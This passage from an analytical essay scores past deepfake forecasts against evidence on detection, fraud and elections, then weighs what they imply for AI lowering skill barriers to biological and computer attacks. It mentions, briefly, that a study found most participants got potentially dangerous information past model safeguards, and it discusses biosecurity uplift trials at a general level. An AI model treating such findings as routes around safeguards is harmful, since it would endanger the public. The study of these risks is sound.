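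The expertise needed to make a fake has changed since 2023. At that time, the forum's guides told makers to collect 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of a person, about as many as Ume used for Tom Cruise. Newer tools could work from a single picture, but members said they failed on difficult angles or when something covered the face. The market therefore split into quick, poor fakes and expensive custom ones. By 2026, people could fake a short clip or a phone call without an expert, using Shykula's automatic process or cheap voice-cloning services. Nobody has repeated the study of commissioned videos since these tools appeared, so it is unclear how much work is left for the experts who make expensive custom fakes.

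People still pay for fakes they could apparently make themselves, perhaps to save time or to get round a company's restrictions, so these sales don't prove that making fakes is hard. In 2023 a seller on one of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied offered to turn photographs of women into nude images for $1 each. Hughes and colleagues take the demand for such services as a sign that safeguards on mainstream tools had created a separate barrier, and suggest tracking prices to see whether that barrier lasts. A fall in price would be hard to interpret, though, because better tools and weaker safeguards would both cause one.

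Running a live deception still takes skill, mostly social skill. Software can supply the face, the voice and much of the wording, but in the best-documented operations of 2026 people still handled the victims. Easy tools therefore help a fraud gang more than a lone beginner, because the gang already has people to do the other jobs.

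## Scoring the predictions and explaining the misses

The evidence settles eight of the twelve claims. The other four are undecidable, mostly because nobody has made the necessary measurements. The last column gives confidence in the verdict, so "undecidable" with high confidence means that existing evidence almost certainly can't settle the claim.

| No. | Claim | Forecaster | By when | Measure | Verdict | Confidence |
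| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Novices can make recognisable face-swapped sexual images | Brundage and colleagues; Chesney and Citron | February 2023 | Skill the tools required | Right | High |
| 2 | Novices can clone a private person's voice well enough for a hurried phone call | Brundage and colleagues | February 2023 | Skill required; listening tests | Right but late | Medium |
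| 3 | Novices' videos of public figures survive forensic scrutiny | Chesney and Citron, on a strong reading | End of 2025 | Experts' error rate | Undecidable | High |
| 4 | Untrained people make most synthetic intimate imagery | Chesney and Citron, by implication | End of 2025 | Surveys and case records | Right | Medium |
| 5 | A malicious political deepfake passes 2 million views before anyone debunks it | Schiff and others | November 2020 | Views at debunking | Wrong | High |
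| 6 | A deepfake changes a national election result | Chesney and Citron | End of 2025 | Votes moved, against the margin | Wrong | Medium |
| 7 | Detection stops most common fakes before they spread | Hwang | Up to the end of 2025 | Share removed, and how fast | Wrong | Medium |
| 8 | Well-resourced groups with custom models make the most damaging political fakes | Hwang | Up to the end of 2025 | Origin of the worst cases | Undecidable | Medium |
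| 9 | People with little public footage or audio stay hard to fake | Hwang | Up to the end of 2025 | Least material needed | Wrong | High |
| 10 | Cloned voices stay rare in random scam calls | Bateman | Up to the end of 2025 | Share of scams with a confirmed clone | Undecidable | High |
| 11 | Losses stay too small to affect a healthy economy | Bateman | Up to the end of 2025 | Losses, against national income | Right | High |
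| 12 | 90% of online content is synthetic | Headlines citing Europol | 2026 | A random sample | Undecidable | High |

Claim 2 came true later than predicted because the voices that students cloned in the 2023 experiment did not sound enough like their target. By 2025 a cheap service usually fooled strangers, though nobody has tested it on relatives.

The nearest evidence for claim 3 comes from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Their team labelled suspicious media from the internet, and a second check of part of it reversed the real-or-fake verdict for 2.1% of videos and no images. But the analysts often worked by finding the original footage, they left out anything they couldn't decide, and both checks could have made the same mistake. *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (PYMNTS, June 2026) reported that even Farid had begun to doubt his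 own abilities. That is worrying, but it doesn't provide an error rate, and it came after the deadline.

The score of "wrong" for claim 6 applies only to the version with a deadline, not to Chesney and Citron's original, which had none. Confidence in that score is only medium because nobody can measure the effect of the Slovak recording. Claim 8 is unresolved because of the same recording. The fake Biden call, made with a public tool for $1, counts against Hwang's prediction, but nobody knows who made the Slovak fake.

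Scoring claim 10 requires a count of voice clones, which no police force has. Bateman's reason for the claim, that cloning would not be profitable in mass calling, now looks weaker. *SENTRY* (2026) cites a large study in which AI-generated voices persuaded more than 36% of people to comply in emotionally charged scenarios. But an AI-generated voice need not copy a particular person, so the finding is more relevant to automated calls than to calls that clone a grandchild's voice.

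In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*, Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. That would make claim 12 wrong for such content, but it is one expert's estimate, and "fake" may include material that AI did not make.

The alarmed forecasters got two of their first six claims right, one right but late and two wrong. Of the sceptics' five, one was right and two were wrong. The sceptics also deserve credit for opposing claim 5. CNET's *Deepfakes’ biggest threat to the 2020 US election isn’t what you’d think* (May 2020) reported that experts thought a fake of a candidate was unlikely to disrupt that year's vote, and they were right. Splitting one claim into two would change either side's score, so the reasons for the misses are more informative than the totals.

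### Did detection keep common fakes in check?

Hwang expected detectors to learn from the output of popular tools, and platforms to use those detectors to remove fakes. The evidence supports the prediction about learning much better than the one about removal.

Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Chandra and colleagues took nine open-source detectors that did well on laboratory datasets and tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024.

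| Medium | AUC on the detectors' original test sets | AUC on material in circulation | Best accuracy after retraining | Best commercial accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 75% | 78% |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 86% | 89% |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 69% | 82% |

The paper describes this as a fall in AUC of 45% to 50%, although its own video figures imply about 41%. Both percentages understate the loss. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a detector that falls from 0.95 to 0.51 has lost almost all its ability.

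The test was hard because people mostly submitted items they could not judge themselves, so the typical fake may be easier to catch. The score for commercial audio detectors is inflated because the analysts used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings.

Later tests still found large gaps. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) found that fewer than half of the detectors tested scored above 0.6 on new, high-quality fake images. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used real political deepfakes and found that the best academic or government detector scored about 0.75 on images and 0.74 on video. Paid tools generally did better. The most recent evaluation, *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested detectors on clips from five social media platforms. One detector's accuracy fell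 from 99% in the laboratory to 69% on these clips. Ordinary captions and stickers were enough to cause errors in many detectors.

Retraining does help, as Hwang expected. In Chandra's study, the best open-source audio detector's AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.92 after training on part of the new material. Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025), in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, raised a simple image detector to 81% accuracy on the same benchmark, almost level with the best commercial product. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, found that regular updates raised their own company's video detector's score from 0.864 to 0.936 on fakes from generators the original version had not been trained on.

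One result in Yang's study seems to support Hwang directly. Detectors caught 93.7% of fakes from a widely used face-swapping program, but only 79% to 84% from three other methods. However, one of those harder-to-detect methods dates from the same year as the program. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to technique, since the program alters only the face while two of the others redraw the whole picture.

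Removing fakes from a platform is harder than scoring well on a test, because most uploads are genuine. Miyachi and Uys's detector caught 24% of the fakes in Chandra's collection when it was set to flag only 1% of genuine videos. If a platform received a million videos and 10,000 of them were deepfakes, the detector at that setting would catch 2,400 fakes, miss 7,600 and wrongly flag 9,900 genuine videos. A company could send the flagged videos to human reviewers, but it could not safely delete them all automatically.

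Platforms don't publish the share of deepfakes they remove, so confidence in the verdict on claim 7 is only medium. The indirect evidence goes against Hwang's prediction. According to Lawfare, Hwang expected platforms to leave deepfakes "relegated to sites with too few users to have a major effect". But one of those sites had drawn 1.5 billion views by late 2023, and two years later Grok was making sexualised images on X itself.

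Hwang also recommended giving everyone access to good detectors, but Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya pointed out in *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (2021) that wider access also makes a detector easier to evade. For phone calls, *SENTRY* describes current defence as analysis after the fact, when the victim may already have paid.

### Did scarce data protect ordinary people?

Hwang's claim that scarce footage would protect people was fair for the 2017 method, which had to learn each new face separately. But researchers had already published models that needed very little data from the target. By 2026 one photograph was enough to start from, and *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper about one company's detectors, says voice cloning needs only seconds of audio.

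More source material of a person still makes for a better fake, so ordinary people may remain harder to fake in a long video that has to convince their friends. But they have little protection against a fake sexual image or a short call in a cloned voice.

Hwang also treated collecting data as a burden, which it is for a foreign intelligence service that wants pictures of a private citizen, but a classmate or former partner may already have hundreds. People who know a private citizen are often the best placed to fake them, and are also the most likely to want to.

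### What the detection researchers studied

Raza's audit helps explain why detectors did so little about the most common abuse. Raza sorted 438 detection papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed, excluding 49 that named no specific threat. Of the remaining 389, 276 (71%) dealt with face-swapped or talking-head video of public figures and 111 with synthetic voices. One paper dealt with intimate images made by the victim's peers, one with fakes shared in private messages, and none with live calls. The 13 most widely cited test sets had the same gaps.

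Raza sorted the papers using keyword rules, and nobody checked a sample by hand. But Raza resolved ties against the study's thesis, and estimates that papers on public-figure video would still make up about half of the total if every doubtful label were wrong. The search also found few papers from conferences on security and human-computer interaction, where work on victims and platforms is more likely to appear.

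The definition of "public-figure" research is also a problem, because it includes papers that use standard face-swapping test sets, some of which show paid actors. A detector built on an actor's face might also work on a schoolgirl's. Raza replies that no paper in the collection tested this, so the 71% is better evidence of whose faces researchers tested on than of whom their detectors could protect.

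The evidence for the other half of Raza's comparison, the growth in harm, is weaker. It combines complaints to the FBI, videos assessed by the IWF, surveys of victims and well-known incidents. These are counted in different units and may overlap, so Raza claims only that harm grew and doesn't give a total.

Researchers also had good reason to avoid the subject, because they can't legally collect abuse images of children, and sharing intimate pictures of adults would harm the victims again. This undermines Hwang's argument too, since the most harmful common fakes often can't be put in a public training set.

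### Three readings of the record

On the first reading, the predictions came true because untrained people did make convincing fakes and cause serious harm, which was the central warning. This reading relies on claims 1, 2 and 4, and on surveys suggesting that more than a million children became victims in a single year.

It can also count harm that involved no fake. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn't the deepfakes themselves* (2019) describes how Gabon's government released a video of its president, Ali Bongo, after the public had not seen him for months. Many people thought the video was a deepfake, and a week later soldiers attempted a coup, citing it as part of their motivation. Forensic analysis found no manipulation. Gabon was already tense, so they might have attempted the coup anyway.

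Some evidence suggests that doubt is growing. Listeners in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) mistook 35.9% of real recordings for fakes, compared with 27.3% in an earlier study, though they were about as good at recognising fake speech (71.2% against 72.9%). People asked to look for fakes may be more suspicious than they are in daily life, so these figures don't measure everyday distrust.

The case that the predictions were overblown relies on claims 5, 6 and 11. Politicians warned that deepfakes would pollute elections, but none is known to have decided one. Complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of reported American internet crime losses, and cheapfakes greatly outnumbered AI fakes in the 2024 election. On this reading, anyone who prepared for a political catastrophe prepared for the wrong thing. But the argument works only if one ignores sexual abuse or assumes nobody had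 warned about it.

*Lawfare* described how the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub stopped writing for months after someone circulated a fake sex video of her in 2018. Henry Ajder of Deeptrace told MIT Technology Review in 2019 that hype about politics had "overshadowed the real cases". In 2021, Leibowicz and colleagues warned that a consumer tool could soon let anyone make fake nude pictures.

The third reading is that the forecasters were right about access but wrong about which harms would grow, which is close to Raza's position. This reading requires claims 1, 2 and 4 to be right and claims 5 and 6 to be wrong, and it fits the verdicts best. But it is unfair to the forecasters who did predict the abuse. The larger mistake was giving the political forecasts most of the attention.

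### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

Meneses argued that warnings led to new rules, laws and public caution, which kept deepfakes out of the 2020 election. Raza considered a similar argument, that detection research protected the 2024 elections, and rejected it for three reasons. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught the known fakes, mostly without detectors. The platforms' transparency reports don't show that the platforms used deepfake detectors widely enough to protect several national elections. And nobody has produced a record of dangerous fakes that detection stopped.

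These are good reasons to doubt that detectors prevented a catastrophe, but the warnings may still have had an effect. A journalist who has heard about deepfakes is more likely to check a suspicious recording. PolitiFact also described campaigns that avoided AI for fear of a backlash, which is some evidence of deterrence.

Slow, difficult tools are a simpler explanation than the warnings for the misses in 2018 and 2020. The warnings may have mattered more in 2024, when the tools were easier to use, but by 2026 campaigns were spending heavily on AI advertisements anyway. Warnings about sexual deepfakes evidently did not stop them either.

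Victims may not report an image in a private chat or realise that a caller's voice was synthetic, so the true figures for abuse and fraud could be much higher than those reported. That could change the assessment of claim 10. It is unlikely to make claim 5 correct, because a video with 2 million views is difficult to overlook. Claim 11 would still hold, since AI-related losses would have to be more than 300 times the reported $893 million to reach 1% of the American economy.

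### How much would have happened without AI?

Kapoor and colleagues designed their marginal risk framework for AI models that anyone can download. Its six steps also work for synthetic media in general if the comparison is with the means people had before.

| Step | Sexual images | Impersonation by phone | Election fakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | People humiliating someone they know | Criminals posing as relatives or executives | Campaigns or governments misleading voters |
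| Existing risk | Photo editing and leaked genuine pictures | Impostors who use their own voices | Cheapfakes, false text and hired impersonators |
| Existing defences | Reporting and removal, often slow | Calling back and checking payments | Denials and fact-checks |
| Evidence of added harm | Strong, especially in schools | Weak | Weak |
| Ease of further defence | Hard, because proof of fakery may not help | Easier, because a call back to a known number defeats even a perfect clone | Easier for public statements than for private conversations |
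| Main assumption | Few of these offenders would have edited photographs by hand | Unrecognised clones are not very common | Experiments with older fakes still apply |

The added harm is clearest for sexual images. AI can make a fake from an ordinary picture, so it exposed people who had never taken an intimate one. It also gave the means to children who would probably not have learned photo editing to do this. Even without AI, some of the offenders would have bullied their victims in another way, and people shared stolen intimate photographs long before 2017.

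Raza argues that voice-clone scams at their present volume did not exist before consumer voice tools. That is true, but it doesn't establish that the tools added risk, because a criminal who now clones voices may have been running the same scam without cloning. The better test is whether impersonation scams overall grew unusually fast. Judging by reported losses, they apparently did not.

In elections, AI mostly replaced work that a campaign could have bought for a few hundred dollars. AI could still add more risk in a country with a short campaign and few fact-checkers, or when the fake is of a private conversation.

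### Why some harms grew and others did not

How good a fake has to be explains much of when novices became able to make it. A sexual image only has to be recognisable, and novices could make one by 2023. A cloned voice has to resemble a particular person, which took novices about two years longer. It is still unknown whether a novice can make a video that passes a forensic examination.

The number of motivated people also matters. Almost every school has pupils who might humiliate a classmate on impulse, so when a tool takes only a minute to use, there can be many offenders even if only a tiny share of pupils use it. Far fewer people want to change a national election, and those who do often have staff and money. The skill barrier was already low for them, so removing it could add little.

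The spread of easy tools has the most effect where making the fake was the hardest step, as it was for a teenager with a grudge against a classmate. It has less effect on fraud and propaganda, where persuading people is still hard.

This explanation is easy to fit to the evidence because it was made after the fact and is based on only a few kinds of harm. Phone fraud is the most useful case for separating the three factors. Many criminals want to commit it, and a poor phone connection lowers the quality threshold for a cloned voice, yet the measured effect of cloning is small. That suggests the hardest step matters most, unless police and victims are failing to detect most of the clones.

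## What the case implies for claims about biological weapons

The claim that AI removes the skill barrier is most alarming in biology. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that AI models and open-source biological tools can "substitute for previously tacit knowledge acquired with decades of experience". CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that the barriers to bioterrorism will fall faster as AI and biotechnology develop.

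A trial can test the claim that AI lets people without laboratory training do work that only trained biologists could do before. This claim is narrower than a forecast of attacks, because an attack would take more than laboratory work. For synthetic media, forecasts about access were much more accurate than forecasts about elections, so evidence for the claim about laboratory work would not establish that attacks will follow.

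### How biology differs from making fakes

| Feature | Synthetic media | Biological weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of work | Digital | Partly digital, but mostly physical |
| Speed of feedback | Minutes, and anyone can judge the result | Days or weeks, often with a laboratory test |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Almost nothing | Time, materials, and a risk of infection or discovery |
| Can a product contain the skill? | Yes, and copies cost almost nothing | Advice and design, yes; handling living material, only partly |
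| Can the user hire the skill? | Yes, for an average of $87.50 on one forum | Partly, from suppliers who can refuse an order |
| Control over materials | None, since a photograph or recording is enough | Export controls and checks by suppliers |
| Motivated people | Very many | Very few |
| Harm per success | Usually one person or company | Possibly many thousands of deaths |

Most of these differences suggest that AI will have a smaller or slower effect in biology. For example, someone who dislikes a face-swap can try again at once and learn something each time, while someone growing cells may wait days to find out that an attempt has failed, and still not know why.

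A physical programme is also easier to discover. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, notes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that the Soviet Union, Iraq and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sometimes stopped work, moved equipment or destroyed material because they feared an inspection or the police.

The last row points the other way. If one success could kill thousands of people, even a small increase in its probability matters.

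### Why written instructions were not enough

The argument that tacit knowledge protects us from weapons was first made in detail about nuclear bombs. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world would in an important sense have "uninvented" the bomb. They summarised their evidence in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union measurements and a detailed description of the American design. The Soviet Union still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Some of that time went into producing plutonium, so missing know-how does not explain the whole delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short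 cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

Kathleen Vogel applied the argument to biology. In 2002, virologists in New York alarmed policymakers by building a virus from commercially available materials. According to her paper *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013), the experiment succeeded only after the researchers had learned to recognise by sight and feel when one preparation was ready. People without that skill failed to repeat the work, even with the written protocol and free access to materials.

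The Soviet anthrax programme is the best historical evidence. A Russian institute designed the weapon and sent samples and extensive protocols to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley reports that the factory's staff could not produce it until some of the designers joined them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions took another three years, and production took five years in all. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) had already concluded in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, from the American and Soviet programmes, that gathering the right information and experts does not guarantee success.

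At Stepnogorsk, detailed documents were not enough even for professionals with state backing. But they were trying to manufacture a military weapon on an industrial scale, which requires much higher quality than a small group would need. They also eventually succeeded. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, cites an estimate that the Soviet Union made "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria. The missing know-how delayed the programme by years, and AI that shortened such a delay would be dangerous even if it did not remove the barrier completely.

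### Can teaching, machines or contractors replace know-how?

How much AI can replace depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) uses a classification that goes back to Collins, the sociologist who studied the laser builders. "Weak" tacit knowledge could be written down, but nobody has done so. The short capacitor lead is an example, and a well-informed chatbot might supply a detail like that. "Somatic" knowledge is in the hands and senses, and a person gets it by practising. "Collective" knowledge develops when specialists work together, so no single member has all of it.

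Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that sceptics overstate the barrier by combining easy skills with difficult ones. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to run a whole procedure in order, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies, in effect, that assessments which stop at producing an agent ignore the later stages where professional programmes failed.

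Both sides use the same student competition, iGEM, as evidence. The SecureBio scientists point out that 7,500 students take part each year and that even high-school students become competent quickly. Jefferson and colleagues cite observers who found that teams had a lot of help from senior scientists, and that students with biological training did most of the laboratory work. One student who had hoped to learn laboratory work gave up after a few weeks. So beginners can learn with a good teacher nearby, but we can't tell from the competition whether a chatbot could replace the teacher.

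Automation is the closest biological equivalent of a face-swapping app, because a machine would do the physical work. *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* (Béchard) describes a planned American government laboratory with 97 robots, due to open by 2030. However, a novice can't download a laboratory like an app, and its owners can see who uses it and for what. For now, AI seems to help more with desk work. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

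Contract services can also take over some of the work. Companies already make DNA to order, so a customer doesn't need the skill to make it, but the supplier can check what the order is for. The protection depends on how carefully suppliers check, and the voice-cloning companies that accepted a ticked box as proof of consent are a discouraging precedent.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about novices in a real laboratory comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. They then randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,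 with the models' safety filters off.

The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled how a biologist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals, equipment and a list of materials, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

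| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| A "typical" task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

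The first row is the trial's headline result, which shows no significant difference. But only nine people completed all three tasks, so the interval is wide, running from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of 2.6 times. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. With the rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large benefit, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

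By the 1/p rule, a perfect tool could have raised the success rate on the trial's core tasks about fifteenfold, so the trial left room for a large benefit. For growing cells, the limit was only 1.8-fold, because more than half of the internet group succeeded without such a tool.

Other measures favoured AI slightly. The AI group grew its cells about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model of this progress put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis, and the estimate for a "typical" task, after seeing how few people had finished, so both deserve less weight than the main result. The statistically significant result for regular attenders is also shaky, because the analysis excluded dropouts and tested only for improvement.

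The results give some support to both sides of the argument about know-how. Experts had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge, but most participants learned it within eight weeks. However, 144 of the 153 did not complete the whole core sequence, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find their own materials or combine the tasks into one project.

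### Missing skill or bad advice?

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise the models' mistakes or did not know what to ask. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show the hand movements.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' conversations and notebooks. Before assembling DNA, each person had to choose the right components, which is a computer task rather than a hands-on one. In the AI group, 60 people ordered materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having ordered the right ones. Many of the 56 had ordered several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a last attempt that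 could have worked, and 12 succeeded.

This changes the estimate of how hard the physical work was. The 12 successes are 21% of 56 people, but 41% of the 29 who chose correctly. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished this task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, some of what looked like missing skill was bad advice, and finishing this task was the only step at which the AI group did worse than the internet group.

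Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. The prediction is reasonable, but they tested the models' advice, not whether novices could act on it. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with the newer models and published the results.

Expert opinion is a poor substitute for repeating the trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict the trial's results. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The 17 virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%. Forecasters chosen for their past accuracy came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they too expected AI to double the success rate.

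### Tests on a computer

AI looks much more helpful when participants only have to answer questions or write plans. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better on their own than with a novice using them.

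There was a similar gap between AI test scores and practical results in biology. Before the laboratory trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. Participants in the trial could use o3 for eight weeks, but their success rate on the core tasks did not measurably improve.

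The UK's AI Security Institute has reported stronger results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. Researchers checked feasibility in a real laboratory, which makes this better evidence than a written examination, but the people who wrote feasible plans might still have been unable to carry them out. The institute also found that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with AI. Whether that is uplift depends on how many would succeed without it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at one supposedly hard task.

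Older studies that found little or no uplift are now mainly of historical interest. At RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared attack plans written with and without the chatbots of the time, and found no significant difference in how workable they were. In January 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 students and 50 biologists who had doctorates. The model raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. By 2026 the results for experts had changed. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on a planning exercise with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though no plan was fully workable.

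### What the developers decided

AI companies can't wait for a definitive trial before each release. They set thresholds in advance and add safeguards when they judge that a model has reached one, or when they cannot rule that out, as several companies did in 2025. Anthropic went further in 2026, when it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help people with a basic technical background.

These decisions rest on a low standard of proof, "we cannot rule it out." That standard is sensible when the harm could be enormous and a safeguard imposes little burden. But the decisions don't measure uplift, so the safeguards are not evidence that novices can now make weapons.

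Anthropic's wording also shifts the focus away from complete beginners. A person with some training can spot a bad answer and already has part of the manual skill, so the same advice may help them more. Hong and colleagues deliberately excluded people like this, so their result is weak evidence about this group.

Safeguards on AI models create a permission barrier like the one in commercial video tools, and it may be just as uneven. In Zhang's study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards.

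### How far the parallel with synthetic media goes

Within two years, the students' poor copies of Kevin's voice from 2023 were no longer good evidence that novices could not clone voices. The biology trial used models from the summer of 2025, and some of the mistakes that held its participants back apparently no longer occur. Its null result is therefore weak evidence about the models of December 2026, and weaker evidence about later ones.

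Finished products, not better advice, made voice cloning easy. A chatbot that explains laboratory work is more like the tutorial that Mehta and colleagues gave their students than a finished product. The chatbot can reduce planning errors, perhaps to almost none, but the user still has to keep cells alive and free of contamination.

Biological work also transfers less reliably between laboratories than software does between computers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that differences in water, equipment and local expertise can make a correct protocol fail, and someone has to notice and adjust. AI may become able to help with this too. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of how well models interpret the raw and often ambiguous results of 100 routine laboratory tasks. If a beginner could reliably use a model to find out why an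 experiment failed, the model would replace part of what the visiting Russian scientists did at Stepnogorsk.

Earlier predictions of "de-skilling" in biology were premature. Jefferson and colleagues quote two political scientists who in 2009 called synthetic biology a "well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Five years later, professional laboratories were still struggling with every stage of the process. That record is a reason to doubt confident predictions of when the skill barrier will fall, but not a reason to assume that it will last.

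### Why small harms say little about a rare catastrophe

Sexual deepfakes spread because the tool was quick and many people had a weak motive to use it. That combination is mostly missing in biology. Few people want to cause mass death, and those who do would need weeks of careful work even with excellent advice. The growth of image abuse is therefore poor evidence that biological attacks will grow in the same way.

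The modest losses from voice-clone fraud offer little reassurance about biological weapons. If 99 in 100 fraud attempts fail, the damage is limited and investigators can count both the failures and the successes. Even at that failure rate, one successful biological attack may do more harm than all the fraud.

Nor can anyone estimate the risk by waiting for cases. Suppose that a certain kind of catastrophe has the same probability, q, every year, and that none has happened for ten years. The largest q that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% level, solves

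(1 − q)^10 = 0.05

which gives q ≈ 0.26. Ten quiet years rule out an annual risk above about one in four, but they can't distinguish a risk of 1 in 10 from one of 1 in 10,000. If AI doubled a risk of 0.2% a year, the expected wait for a catastrophe would fall from 500 years to 250, and no count of cases could reveal the change in time to be useful.

Forecasts are therefore almost the only numbers available, although the forecasters misjudged the laboratory trial. Those surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median probability of 0.3% that humans would, by accident or on purpose, cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's results, they lowered the median to 0.2%.

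Parry and colleagues also asked what the forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because the forecasters thought that other steps would still stop most novices and that some outbreaks would not involve novices. If such an outbreak killed 100,000 people, that increase would add 400 expected deaths a year. But the forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median prediction for a repeat of the trial was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

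## What the case implies for claims about computer attacks

In computer security, the claim is that AI lets people with little training carry out attacks that used to need specialists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) states, "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Whether that is true depends heavily on the target, because getting into a neglected device takes far less skill than getting into a well-defended company and staying there.

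### Closer to deepfakes than to biology

An attacker works on a computer and often learns within minutes whether an attempt has failed. Anyone who writes a working attack program can give away or sell copies, and criminals already sell stolen access and hire out their skills.

Unskilled attackers, known as script kiddies, were using ready-made tools long before AI. For example, the code for Mirai, a program that hijacks devices, has been public since 2016. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI agent, meaning a model that runs programs itself instead of only giving advice, can now write and run attack code on demand. The marginal risk is therefore what an agent adds for someone who could already download ready-made tools.

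| Feature | Synthetic media | Computer attacks |
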